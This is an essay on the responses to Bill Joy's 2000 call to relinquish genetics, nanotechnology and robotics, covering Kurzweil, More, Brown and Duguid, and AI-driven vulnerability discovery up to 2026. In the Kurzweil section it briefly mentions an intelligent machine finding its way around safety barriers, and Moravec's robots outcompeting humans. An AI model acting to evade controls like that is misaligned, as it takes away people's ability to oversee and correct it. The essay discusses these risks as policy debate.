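# Responses to Bill Joy's 2000 call to relinquish dangerous technologies

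## What Joy proposed and how his essay was first received

In April 2000 the American magazine Wired published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that humanity should give up some of the most promising technologies of the new century. He was worried about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, which he together called GNR. He included artificial intelligence in robotics. He feared that the products of these fields might copy themselves, spread until no one could recall them, and end the human species. He proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

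Replies to Joy's essay appeared for years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted narrow limits on technology but rejected broad ones. Max More, a philosopher of transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing), wrote a rebuttal. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote about technology and its social setting, thought Joy had overlooked the role of society, and nanotechnologists offered design rules and calculations. Several of these people responded to a bolder proposal than the one Joy had written, though he had made it easy to misread.

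The essay drew attention largely because of who wrote it. Joy had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, helped to develop the Java programming language and co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology. Markoff (2000) pointed out in the New York Times that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

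### From self-replication to relinquishment

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil at a conference and heard him predict that people would become robots or merge with them. In a preprint of Kurzweil's next book, he found a long passage on how humanity might drift into depending on machines it could no longer switch off, written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Nanotechnology had worried Joy less because physicists had persuaded him that it might not work. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits built from single molecules were now practical. That October he gave a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which the Academy later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). In it he described the same dangers as in his later Wired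 essay and illustrated them with several of the same novels, but he asked his audience only to discuss what people want to become. He added the call for relinquishment in the longer Wired version.

Joy's argument starts from self-replication, the ability of an organism or machine to make copies of itself. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered virus or a robot that can build another robot keeps multiplying after its release with no further human effort, so the harm can far outgrow the original act. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy compared this to influenza, where one person sneezes and the virus then keeps copying itself. He had worked for 25 years on computer networks, where runaway copying is familiar but at worst takes down a machine or a network, whereas with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) the damage would be physical.

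Joy's next premise was that the GNR technologies would not require the rare materials and closely guarded information needed for a nuclear weapon, or the large sites that biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need. By 2030, he thought, engineers would be building computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and knowledge alone would then be enough to cause mass destruction. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing GNR for profit and had nothing to gain from publicising the dangers. Together, the two premises implied that a small group, or a single person, could do harm on a scale that only states had managed before.

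Joy described a different catastrophe for each field. In genetics it was a "White Plague", named after Frank Herbert's novel about a molecular biologist who avenges his murdered family with a disease that kills selectively. In nanotechnology it was gray goo, in which tough replicating machines could outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust. A laboratory accident would be enough to start it. The engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which molecule-sized machines called assemblers would build products atom by atom, had himself warned of this danger. For robotics Joy drew on Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who compared humans to the South American marsupials that died out when better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. In Moravec's scenario, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until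 people could not afford to live.

Joy quoted two estimates of humanity's odds of survival. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy attached no time span to either figure and did not explain how either man had reached it. He did mention in a note that Leslie's number rises if one accepts the doomsday argument, which holds on probabilistic grounds that we should be reluctant to think we live exceptionally early in human history. The figures show only that a worried philosopher and a self-described optimist both took the danger seriously.

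Joy then considered two ways to escape the danger. The first was to settle the galaxy by sending self-copying probes from star to star, but most people would stay behind, and the colonists might well take the problem with them. The second was to build defences, or "shields". He recalled the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan-era plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which Arthur C. Clarke had dismissed as nonsense on a national scale. Drexler had suggested defensive nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objected that they might attack the biosphere itself, as a body's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He wrote only that shields against genetics and robotics faced similar difficulties. Speaking to Walker, he added the more general objection that a defender has to stop every virus, including unknown ones, while an attacker needs only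 one to get through.

Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out escape and defence. His argument is therefore only as strong as his case against each, and he dismissed defensive shields in four short paragraphs.

### How relinquishment would work

Joy cited the United States' unilateral and unconditional decision to abandon biological weapons as evidence that people can give up a dangerous technology. By his account, the country reasoned as he did that the weapons took enormous effort to create but could easily be copied by rogue states or terrorists, so developing them would add to the threats against itself. Treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. He hoped that nuclear abolition would come next and build a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies, though he admitted that the US Senate had just rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests.

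Joy acknowledged that GNR would be harder to control than nuclear technology had been in 1945, when military work was fairly separable from commercial work and instruments could detect radioactivity. Businesses would be pursuing GNR everywhere. Inspectors would need a regime like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", and they would have to work in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. Verification becomes harder when forbidden work is difficult to tell from legitimate work, so Joy wanted companies to be far more open, with new kinds of intellectual property protection to make this acceptable to them. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary, even at great personal sacrifice. This followed a call by Hans Bethe, a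 veteran of the wartime atomic bomb project, for all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction.

Joy's premise that anyone with the right knowledge could do the work makes the danger grave, but it also makes relinquishment hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to watch anyone who might have that knowledge. Virginia Postrel argued in Reason's *Joy, to the World* that they would have to cover every garage, basement and mountain hideaway on a planet of six billion people, when the American authorities could not find one suspected bomber in the hills of North Carolina. Moravec said at a Stanford symposium, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, that the possibility of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero" because they need no special materials and work on a small scale. The oath does not help much either, since the vengeful biologist of Herbert's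 novel would not keep it.

### What Joy left open

Joy never specified in the essay what scientists should give up, writing only of "certain kinds of knowledge" and "certain GNR technologies". The essay gives good support for a narrow reading, in which he wanted to relinquish only some work in these fields. He thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, if its developers took proper care. In his remark about verification, he assumed that legitimate work would continue beside the forbidden kind. He also wrote that if humanity could agree on where it was going, "then we might understand what we can and should relinquish", which amounts to admitting that he did not yet know. But he also called genetics, nanotechnology and robotics Pandora's boxes, almost open, and near the end he asked people to find outlets for their creativity beyond "the culture of perpetual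 economic growth". A reader who interpreted the rest of the essay through that passage could easily conclude that he wanted to give up all three fields.

Many critics took Joy to be calling for a halt to research as such, which he never did. Postrel summed up his message as "Technological research must be stopped" and discussed a "total ban". In *It's time to confront high-tech worries* (2000), which the Detroit News ran on 24 March, the columnist Tony Snow wrote that Joy wanted a government-enforced moratorium, and called the cure "effectively unlimited government". A mailing-list post of 10 June, *Article critiquing Bill Joy* (2000), approvingly quoted another critic who thought Joy wanted bans on research and international controls on science. The point about international controls was fair, since Joy had asked for a regime modelled on the one for biological weapons.

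Joy mostly didn't clear this up when he had the chance. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), an interview of 10 April, he said that "something has to be restricted", whether people's actions, the information or the tools. He raised the idea of secret patents but immediately added that he was not proposing it and that it might make things worse. Castillo reported in *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects* that at Harvard in May Joy did not go so far as to call for a body to oversee technology, but thought Americans might have to amend the Constitution to separate speech from weapons.

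Joy was also inconsistent about whom he feared. He told Salon that he worried about "crazy people", not commercial companies. That same year he told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about an ordinary business venture with a disastrous outcome nobody had foreseen. The two dangers call for different remedies. Keeping dangerous tools away from individuals might still allow supervised laboratories to work in every field, but guarding against a business accident means limiting what the laboratories themselves do.

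In Reiss's December 2003 interview, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Joy accepted that he had not written about what needed to be done, and said that a set of solutions would have made the essay less striking. He had published a short list of suggestions in the Washington Post soon after the essay and wished that it had received more attention. He had also drafted a book of prescriptions but held it back because they did not satisfy him. He now said that scientists should police themselves and that he did not want government to do it, which is hard to reconcile with inspections on an unprecedented scale. When Huang interviewed him for *How much do we need to know?* in 2006, his message had become that malign individuals should be denied access to information and technologies of unprecedented power.

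### March 2000 to April 2001

Newspapers were the first to cover the essay. Garreau's *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (2000) appeared in the Washington Post on Sunday 12 March and opened with Joy's suggestion that new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Markoff's report followed on 13 March. Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist on leave from his post as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, usually because change frightened them. Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer and a friend of Joy's, said that very few technologists step back to look at the whole picture. Although Joy had just proposed reining in these developments, he told Markoff that he doubted whether anyone could do so in the commercial world.

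Television and radio took up the story that week. *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, a short notice from Colorado, where Joy lived, lists seven appearances between 13 and 17 March, including ones on NPR, CNN and Charlie Rose. Good Morning America introduced the essay by comparing it to Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Postrel said the comparison came from Joy and added that Einstein had not advised Roosevelt to renounce the bomb.

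People who worried about civil liberties saw a different danger. On 15 March, Peter Trei of RSA Security wrote to two mailing lists, one of them for cryptographers, under the heading *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research* (2000). The message went out again that evening on Politech, a list about politics and technology. Trei was worried because Joy was credible: he was "not a nut" and had "reputation capital to burn". Trei predicted that the article would be "manna from heaven" to anyone who wanted tighter control over people, and that they would cite it against privacy and anonymity. His concern had some basis, since Joy himself had conceded that his proposal would involve a loss of privacy.

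Two days later The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called the essay a landmark and recommended it, but found the verification scheme impractical and doubted that a robotic world would come within its readers' lifetimes, if at all. The writer also wondered whether someone might one day prove that a machine's intelligence cannot exceed its inventor's, though no such proof has appeared.

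Joy met his opponents on 1 April at the Stanford symposium that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had organised. The list of participants that Engelbart forwarded in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (2000) included Kurzweil, Moravec and the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. Salon reported that the crowd of about 1,000 responded well to Joy's call for limits but that his fellow scientists were unconvinced. Chaudhry found the same split in *Valley to Bill Joy* (2000), a Wired News story of 5 April whose full headline portrayed the Valley as snoring. Merkle told her that relinquishment was foolish if other countries might develop the technology anyway. Joy said that there had been no broad outpouring of concern within the industry and that ordinary people seemed "more able to get the point". He had sent the essay to a few hundred senior staff at Sun. Most did not reply, but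 the 25 replies he received were all supportive.

The best evidence of what Wired's own readers thought is a post to an extropian mailing list on 14 June (extropianism was then the main organised form of transhumanism). *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) described the letters in the magazine's July issue, which filled about ten pages and came from 85 readers. The writer had expected the readers to attack Joy, as the list had done, and was disappointed that most were generally favourable, so he or she had no reason to exaggerate Joy's support. But the favourable letters at a minimum applauded Joy and Wired for opening the subject, which is less than endorsing relinquishment, and the magazine's editors may have chosen which letters to print.

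The well-known people in the post reacted in very different ways. The publisher Tim O'Reilly wished that political leaders would be as moved by Joy's words as Edmund Burke had been by the painter Joshua Reynolds's farewell speech. The novelist Bruce Sterling approved, with some irony, of having one's moral crisis first. Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy differed only over the "granularity" of relinquishment. He preferred a fine-grained kind that gives up particular dangerous designs or practices while the field continues. The extropian was not much reassured, and predicted that every interest group that wanted something banned would soon argue in terms of relinquishment.

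By October 2000, Joy was giving a talk or publishing an article on the subject at least once a week, according to Dixon's *Manifest Technology* (2000). The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy to Speak at Stanford in April* (2001) announced that he would return to Stanford on 5 April 2001 for "Nirvana or Nightmare?", a public conversation with Wired's editor in chief, Katrina Heron, arranged by the business school's Futurist Club. It also said that the essay had set off heated debate among people in science, technology, ethics and policy.

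## Kurzweil and More: broad bans would fail, narrow limits might help

Kurzweil had prompted Joy's alarm in 1998 and often defended it two years later, but he disagreed with Joy's remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, an article for Interactive Week of 23 October, Kurzweil (2000) recalled that he usually ended up taking Joy's side when commentators dismissed self-replicating machines as infeasible. He thought these sceptics wrongly expected progress to continue at its present pace. He estimated that the pace was doubling about every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring as much change as 20,000 years at the rate of 2000. He expected nanoengineered replicators to be at least one decade away and probably more than two, with engineered pathogens arriving sooner.

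### Choosing what to give up

Kurzweil agreed that a responsible society would relinquish some things, but he preferred fine-grained limits to renouncing a whole field, such as nanotechnology, or all technology, as Kaczynski wanted. He took his examples from nanotechnologists. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, proposed that engineers not build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture" would keep the copying instructions on a central server instead of in the machines.

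Kurzweil interpreted Joy as wanting to give up whole fields, and defined relinquishment as "the wholesale abandonment of certain fields of research", but Joy had not written that. Later in the same article, Kurzweil came closer to Joy's text when he said that both of them wanted technology to progress. Joy did not list what he wanted relinquished, so nobody can say how far apart the two men were.

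Kurzweil briefly dismissed renouncing all technology as neither desirable nor feasible. He had several arguments against giving up whole fields. For one of them, he quoted "one observer" who held that modern technology is a unified system, so nobody can remove the bad parts and keep the good ones. Medicine, for instance, depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computing, and on a society rich enough to pay for the equipment. Kurzweil named the observer, Kaczynski, only after the quotation, much as he had in the book Joy read. Kaczynski concluded that the whole system had to go. Kurzweil agreed that the good and bad parts were entangled, but he wanted to keep the system because he thought its benefits outweighed the harm.

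This argument would also rule out the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil supported, because nobody could give up only the bad parts of technology if they can't be separated from the good. He needs a weaker claim, that benefits and dangers are mixed together within a field but can be separated in individual designs. That is plausible for nanotechnology, since a machine that makes useful products in a factory does not need to reproduce outdoors. It is much less plausible for biology, where the same knowledge can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon, and Kurzweil himself pointed out that the broadcast architecture is impossible in living things.

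Kurzweil's other arguments were more practical. Nanotechnology was the result of a trend towards miniaturisation in every branch of engineering, which many separate projects were pursuing for different reasons, so there was no central programme to close. He also argued that, because of competition, relinquishing technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". Joy had conceded much of this when he wrote that commercial pursuit would make his limits hard to verify, but unlike Kurzweil he saw this as a difficulty to overcome rather than a reason not to try.

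Finally, Kurzweil predicted that a ban on a broad area would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. He repeated the prediction in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, adding that society would also lose some of the benefits. He did not name a ban that had worked out this way in either place. Hidden laboratories also have trouble getting money, staff and equipment, which ought to slow them down. But Joy could not easily make that reply, because he had argued that GNR would need no large facilities or rare materials. If he was right about that, there is more reason to worry about the underground work Kurzweil predicted.

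Kurzweil did not think narrow limits would be enough by themselves. He also wanted professional ethics for technologists, oversight by regulators, "immune" responses tailored to each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He noted that intelligence agencies were already using software to pick out words in telephone calls, and he admitted that protecting privacy would be a profound challenge. People who objected to Joy's inspectors could object to Kurzweil's programme too, because it also requires the authorities to watch a great many people.

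### What Kurzweil changed by 2005

Kurzweil reused much of the article, including the passage from Kaczynski, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Earlier, in the Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, he had attributed the idea of forgoing whole fields to Joy's Wired story. In the book, he no longer links broad relinquishment to Joy and instead names the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who thought that people already had enough technology, as the advocate of relinquishment.

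He also strengthened his 2000 argument about work going underground. He wrote that only a worldwide totalitarian system could halt progress in all these fields, and that even this would probably fail to avert the danger, because the responsible people who build defences would lose access to their tools. A ban could therefore do harm by slowing the defenders, even if very few people defied it.

Other additions weakened Kurzweil's own position. His leading example of something to relinquish had been machines that replicate in nature, but he now made exceptions for probes exploring other planetary systems and for defensive nanomachines. The nanotechnologist Robert Freitas had told him that factories could make enough non-replicating defenders to meet any threat. Kurzweil agreed for the early stages, but he expected that defenders would have to replicate on the spot once artificial intelligence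 had made the attackers more varied, which made the rule temporary.

Joy had warned that a self-replicating defensive shield might attack the biosphere. Kurzweil answered that nobody would give up their immune system to avoid autoimmune disease, because they would die within weeks without it. The comparison assumes that the attackers already exist, as germs do. If nobody has built them yet, the shield would create a new danger before there was anything to defend against.

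Kurzweil also conceded that, although design rules would probably prevent accidents, a determined opponent might defeat all of them, as people had defeated the copy protection on music files. He offered no fine-grained limit on artificial intelligence at or above human level, the technology that had first alarmed Joy. He saw no absolute protection against it, because an intelligent machine could find its way around the barriers. His best hope was an open market in which each small advance had to win acceptance from customers, and he admitted that the argument for this was "subtle".

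Kurzweil had listed regulators among the protections in 2000, but he now saw them partly as an obstacle. He still approved of safety rules, which he called essentially fine-grained relinquishment, but complained that American drug approval took five to ten years while a bioterrorist needed no approval. He estimated that each year's delay in treating heart disease meant a million American deaths, which assumes treatments that would save practically everyone the disease kills. He wanted faster approval and far more money for defences, starting with antiviral drugs.

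### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005, Kurzweil and Joy agreed on restricting the full genome of the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918. Scientists had reconstructed the virus, and the US Department of Health and Human Services had put its genome in a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, an opinion article for the New York Times, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing the genome "extremely foolish" and compared it to publishing the design of an atomic bomb.

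Supporters of publication said the data would help scientists around the world detect and resist future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy replied that researchers could publish the useful findings without the whole sequence, and could perhaps share the sequence with scientists who gave suitable assurances about security. They called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publication, and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against biological viruses. The Foresight Institute relayed both calls to its readers. Kurzweil and Joy compared taking the genome back to gathering horses into a barn, and knew they were too late to stop its publication.

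This is about as close as Joy and Kurzweil came to a common policy. It is narrower than relinquishment as Joy defined it, which included limiting the pursuit of knowledge, because the article objected to publishing the genome but not to reconstructing the virus. It is also hard to reconcile with part of Kurzweil's book of the same year, where he argued that computer viruses were kept under control because knowledge was widely available to responsible practitioners, and that restricting it would have made things less stable. He could answer that vetted scientists would still have the genome, but somebody would have to decide who is responsible, and any defender the vetting missed would have to work without the data.

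### More's two charges

Max More was less willing to compromise with Joy. The Extropy Institute, the extropians' think tank, published his rebuttal, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, on 7 May 2000. More called relinquishment "ethically appalling" and unworkable, and credited Kurzweil as the first to argue that it was unworkable.

Max More thought a broad ban was unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them wealth, health and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. More welcomed fine-grained limits such as Merkle's, but expected reckless or hostile developers to ignore those too. He concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster, so that they would have the best defences when somebody else's machines attacked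 or escaped. He also thought people should absorb artificial intelligence into their bodies and organisations as it developed, to avoid a contest between humans and machines.

The moral charge begins with a comparison to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief costs little and disbelief risks eternal damnation. More thought Joy was reasoning in the same way about extinction. The calculation is easier to see in symbols. Let *p* be the chance of extinction if development continues, *q* the chance under relinquishment, *L* the loss if humanity dies out, and *C* the cost of doing without the technologies. Relinquishment is then worthwhile if

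(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

Because *L* is enormous, even a small reduction in risk seems to justify almost any cost. More accused Joy of loading the dice, as Pascal had. He put the chance of global relinquishment at practically zero, which leaves *q* no lower than *p*, but he did not argue that *p* itself was small. He considered partial relinquishment worse because it amounted to unilateral disarmament, in which responsible people would give up their tools and hateful people would keep theirs. In that case *q* is larger than *p*, the left side of the inequality is negative, and a large *L* becomes a reason not to relinquish anything important.

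I think this is the strongest part of More's essay, but it depends on a forecast for which he offered only the nuclear example.

He never mentions Joy's main example, the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, which the country expected to make it safer. The comparison to Pascal is also inexact. Pascal had no evidence about the odds, but Joy quoted two estimates that, though poorly supported, both put the danger far above a remote possibility.

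More also thought that Joy had set *C* much too low. Billions of people suffered from hunger and from diseases that genetic engineering and nanotechnology might cure. He described ageing and death as the "serial extinction of humanity", in which everyone dies one at a time, and argued that anyone who held back the technologies that might stop them was complicit. These deaths belong in the calculation, but they are not the same kind of loss as extinction, because a generation that dies of old age leaves descendants who may still find the cure. *C* also depends on how much is given up. More assumed that Joy would stop progress in robotics, artificial intelligence and related fields, and pointed to patients who were regaining hearing and sight through implants, but a ban on a few dangerous designs need not affect those patients.

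More recognised that a difference of values underlay the calculation. He found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate", and wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who prize knowledge and progress. Evidence about *p* and *q* could not settle that difference. Joy had taken the opposite view in his essay, warning against pursuing near immortality without counting the added risk of extinction.

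More criticized Joy for not doing his reading, but misreported Joy's essay several times. He wrote that Joy's fears began with a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec. It was actually between Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle, who was arguing that robots could not be conscious. More also said that Joy showed no sign of knowing the literature, apart from attending a Foresight conference in 1989, and that he gave the Foresight Institute no credit for planning against the dangers. But Joy had spoken at that conference, had reread Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and its section on dangers, and described the institute's purpose in its own words. He also discussed Drexler's proposed shield and cited a paper on regulating nanotechnology from the institute's website. More wrongly claimed that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's scenario of people merging with machines. Joy did discuss it, and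 doubted that anyone who merged with a machine would still be human.

More could have made the better complaint that Joy called some of Drexler's safeguards "naive" but explained his objection only to the shield, and never mentioned Merkle's architecture. More was also only partly right that Joy's plan assumed "we could agree, as a species". Joy did not assume this, since he put an "if" in front of those words and warned of an arms race if people did not agree. But he had no plan for what to do in that case.

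### Computer viruses as a test case

Kurzweil and More both relied on defences keeping up with attacks. More gave no example of this happening, while Kurzweil gave the example of computer viruses. He recalled that when viruses first appeared, people feared they would destroy computer networks, but an "immune system" of protective software developed in response. He put the damage from viruses at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit of computers and communication links. He gave no source for the figure and did not explain how he had measured the damage or the benefit.

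In the 2005 book he wrote only of "a small fraction". He had also become more cautious about computer viruses. In 2000 he had accepted that they lacked the lethal potential of biological viruses, but in the book he observed that software ran emergency call centres, hospital monitors and aircraft, and that the struggle against malicious programs would never end. He still considered them mostly a nuisance.

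By 2026, artificial intelligence had greatly increased the number of known software flaws, which viruses and human intruders exploit. Loupia (2026) reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, a November article for the French site Clubic, that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new flaws since January, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck said that researchers had found most of them with the help of AI. A larger count is not necessarily bad, because defenders must find a flaw before they can repair it.

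The share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4 percent, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs* (a CVE is an entry in the public register of flaws). Because the total had doubled, about twice as many flaws were exploited, roughly 1,400 compared with 700. Google's researchers use a much stricter count and found a smaller rise, from 127 flaws both disclosed and exploited in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. They attributed the increase mainly to attackers who quickly exploit flaws that are already public, possibly using AI to study the repairs. The open knowledge that Kurzweil credited with protecting computers also helps attackers.

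Fixes were also falling behind discoveries, at least where outsiders could count them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to a powerful model to find flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), an Infosecurity Magazine story, reported a VulnCheck researcher's finding that only 217 flaws had fixes after seven months, despite thousands of reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) added that Anthropic had listed nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 more fixes.

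Those numbers make the backlog look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, pointed out that Anthropic's public ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. Many of the findings are also unconfirmed. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) said that the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws but its staff had been able to review only about 6,000. Machines had sped up the search, but people still had to check the results and make the repairs.

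A count of flaws measures neither the damage from attacks nor the benefits of computing, so none of this refutes Kurzweil's figure. In a Newsweek report of 25 November, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, Matthews (2026) mentioned that outages and cyberattacks had "crippled" the United States and the wider world some weeks earlier, but gave no cost. But the 2026 evidence does count against Kurzweil's picture of an immune system that reliably keeps pace.

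Even if Kurzweil's figure is right, it compares total damage with total benefit, which does not address Joy's worry about a single event from which nobody could recover. Computer defenders can survive many successful attacks because they learn from them, repair the flaw and restore what they can. Kurzweil replied that people would respond far more intensely to a replicator that could kill on a large scale. Perhaps they would, but the record of computer viruses is not evidence of this, since by his own account the response to them was "relatively relaxed".

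## Brown, Duguid and other sceptics: Joy left out society and overrated the machines

Kurzweil and More both expected better technology to protect people from dangerous technology. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of technology at Berkeley, expected more from society. Their reply to Joy, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), appeared in the magazine The Industry Standard on 13 April 2000. They agreed that Joy could see a technological "juggernaut" coming, but thought he saw no way to control it because he was looking only at technology.

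Brown and Duguid's central claim was that technology and society shape each other. Gunpowder, the printing press and the railway changed societies, but governments, courts, markets and protest movements also slow technologies down or redirect them. Forecasters who forget this tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. They found three such leaps in Joy's essay: from genetic engineering to a "white plague", from computer simulations of nanomachines to nanotechnology out of control, and from peptides (short chains of amino acids) that copy themselves to a species of robots.

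The claim that Joy left out society is only partly fair. He had written about commercial competition, arms treaties, inspections and a professional oath. But he treated controls on GNR as something people had yet to build, whereas Brown and Duguid thought many were already working.

### Reactors and modified crops

Brown and Duguid's main precedent was civilian nuclear power. In the 1950s enthusiasts predicted a small reactor in every home, expecting innovation to keep making reactors smaller and cheaper. Instead, environmentalists, protesters, regulators and worried neighbours of the failed reactors at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl helped slow the industry "to a crawl". In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of their reply, Brown and Duguid (2001) add that as late as 1974 experts forecast about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, when the country actually had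 about 100.

Social resistance is only part of the explanation. Brown and Duguid also mentioned money, scientific limits and unforeseen technical problems. The household reactor may never have been practical. They noted that Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime atomic bomb laboratory, wrote in 1945 that he did not expect nuclear units to run cars or aeroplanes.

Genetically modified crops were a more recent case. A year before the first reply, the big agricultural companies had seemed unstoppable. Then Cargill met protests against its patents in poorer countries, Monsanto suspended research on sterile seeds, and consumers boycotted modified foods. In 2001 Brown and Duguid added StarLink, a modified maize that had contaminated other crops. Aventis CropScience had earned less than $1 million from licensing it and was spending hundreds of millions on the contamination. They also quoted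 a disappointed supporter who told the New York Times that food biotechnology was "dead". He was wrong, since most of the maize and soya American farmers grow today is genetically modified.

Even so, these cases show that the public can slow a technology that powerful companies want to sell. This supports Joy against critics such as More, who thought restraint was hopeless. Monsanto gave up a line of research, at least for a time, which is close to what Joy meant by relinquishment. But the public was not objecting to self-replication, the danger Joy had in mind. Crops with sterile seeds cannot spread by themselves, so the work Monsanto stopped would have limited that danger.

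Both industries also needed large sites, licences or willing customers. Neighbours can protest against a reactor and shoppers can refuse modified maize, but someone who makes a pathogen in secret does not depend on customers. Brown and Duguid thought Joy worried less about malicious use than about technology getting out of control. This fits what Joy told Walker, though he had told Salon the opposite. Brown and Duguid addressed the lone attacker in a footnote about Kaczynski, conceding that people who cut themselves off from society can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". Joy's main argument was that self-replication would remove that limit.

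Another weakness in Brown and Duguid's argument is that much of the resistance to nuclear power and StarLink came after accidents that society could survive. They did give an example of people acting in advance to repair the Y2K bug, a fault in how older software stored dates. But programmers knew what that fault was and the day it would cause problems.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

Brown and Duguid compared Joy to two earlier prophets. Around 1800 the economist Thomas Malthus predicted that population would outgrow the food supply, and a century later H. G. Wells predicted that technology would crush society. In the first version of their reply, Brown and Duguid wrote that both men had helped to prevent the futures they predicted, because society acted on their warnings. They were grateful to Joy for raising the alarm, but believed that he, like Malthus and Wells, had given little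 thought to how people should respond.

Their longer version undercuts this use of Malthus. He had assumed that population doubles every generation while food production grows by a fixed amount. Over the eight generations to 2000, that gives 2⁸ = 256 times as many people and only 1 + 8 = 9 times as much food. The world's population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. Brown and Duguid credited more productive farms and the move to cities, where large families became less necessary and less common. Neither change was a response to Malthus's warning, though they said it did help to justify the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

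In 2001, therefore, they used Malthus as their example of the harm that exaggerated threats can do. Oppenheimer, who had warned about the dangers of the nuclear age, replaced him as their example of a prophet whose warning prevented disaster. They feared that overestimating new dangers could make civil liberties look like "an expendable luxury", much as Trei had feared when Joy's essay came out.

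A warning can defeat itself only if people act on it, so the argument is no reason to relax. Brown and Duguid accepted this and called for "radically new institutions". They recalled that Americans had responded to the upheavals of the late nineteenth century by founding such bodies as the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union, and they pointed to the agencies governments created to deal with atomic energy. But they did not describe a new institution for GNR, leaving much the same gap they had found in Joy's argument.

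### What a replicator needs

The longer version also took up self-replication, which the first version had barely discussed. Brown and Duguid argued that nothing replicates entirely by itself. A tropical seaweed from aquarium outlet pipes was spreading off the coasts of France and California, but only because it had found a suitable place with no predators. A virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs. Merkle had written that artificial replicators work only in "carefully controlled artificial environments". Brown and Duguid therefore expected the first ones to be weak and thought people could control them through their surroundings. People had already controlled germs this way, through handwashing and sanitary codes, and computer users could always disconnect from the network.

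This is a good argument about machines, provided that nobody designs a tougher machine, but it is weaker for biology. A human pathogen needs human bodies, which are everywhere, and an outbreak that eventually subsides can kill a great many people first, as influenza did in 1918. Brown and Duguid agreed that the release of a damaging organism would be grave and doubted only that it would destroy society as a whole. They compared the difference between those two outcomes to the gap "between one million and infinity", but offered no calculation to support this.

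They also trusted laboratories to watch one another. Rival biotechnology firms try to prevent leaks, and scientists who work together can trace a release and share what they know about stopping it. That should help with the business accident Joy described, but not with someone working outside those networks.

### The five-year-old test in 2026

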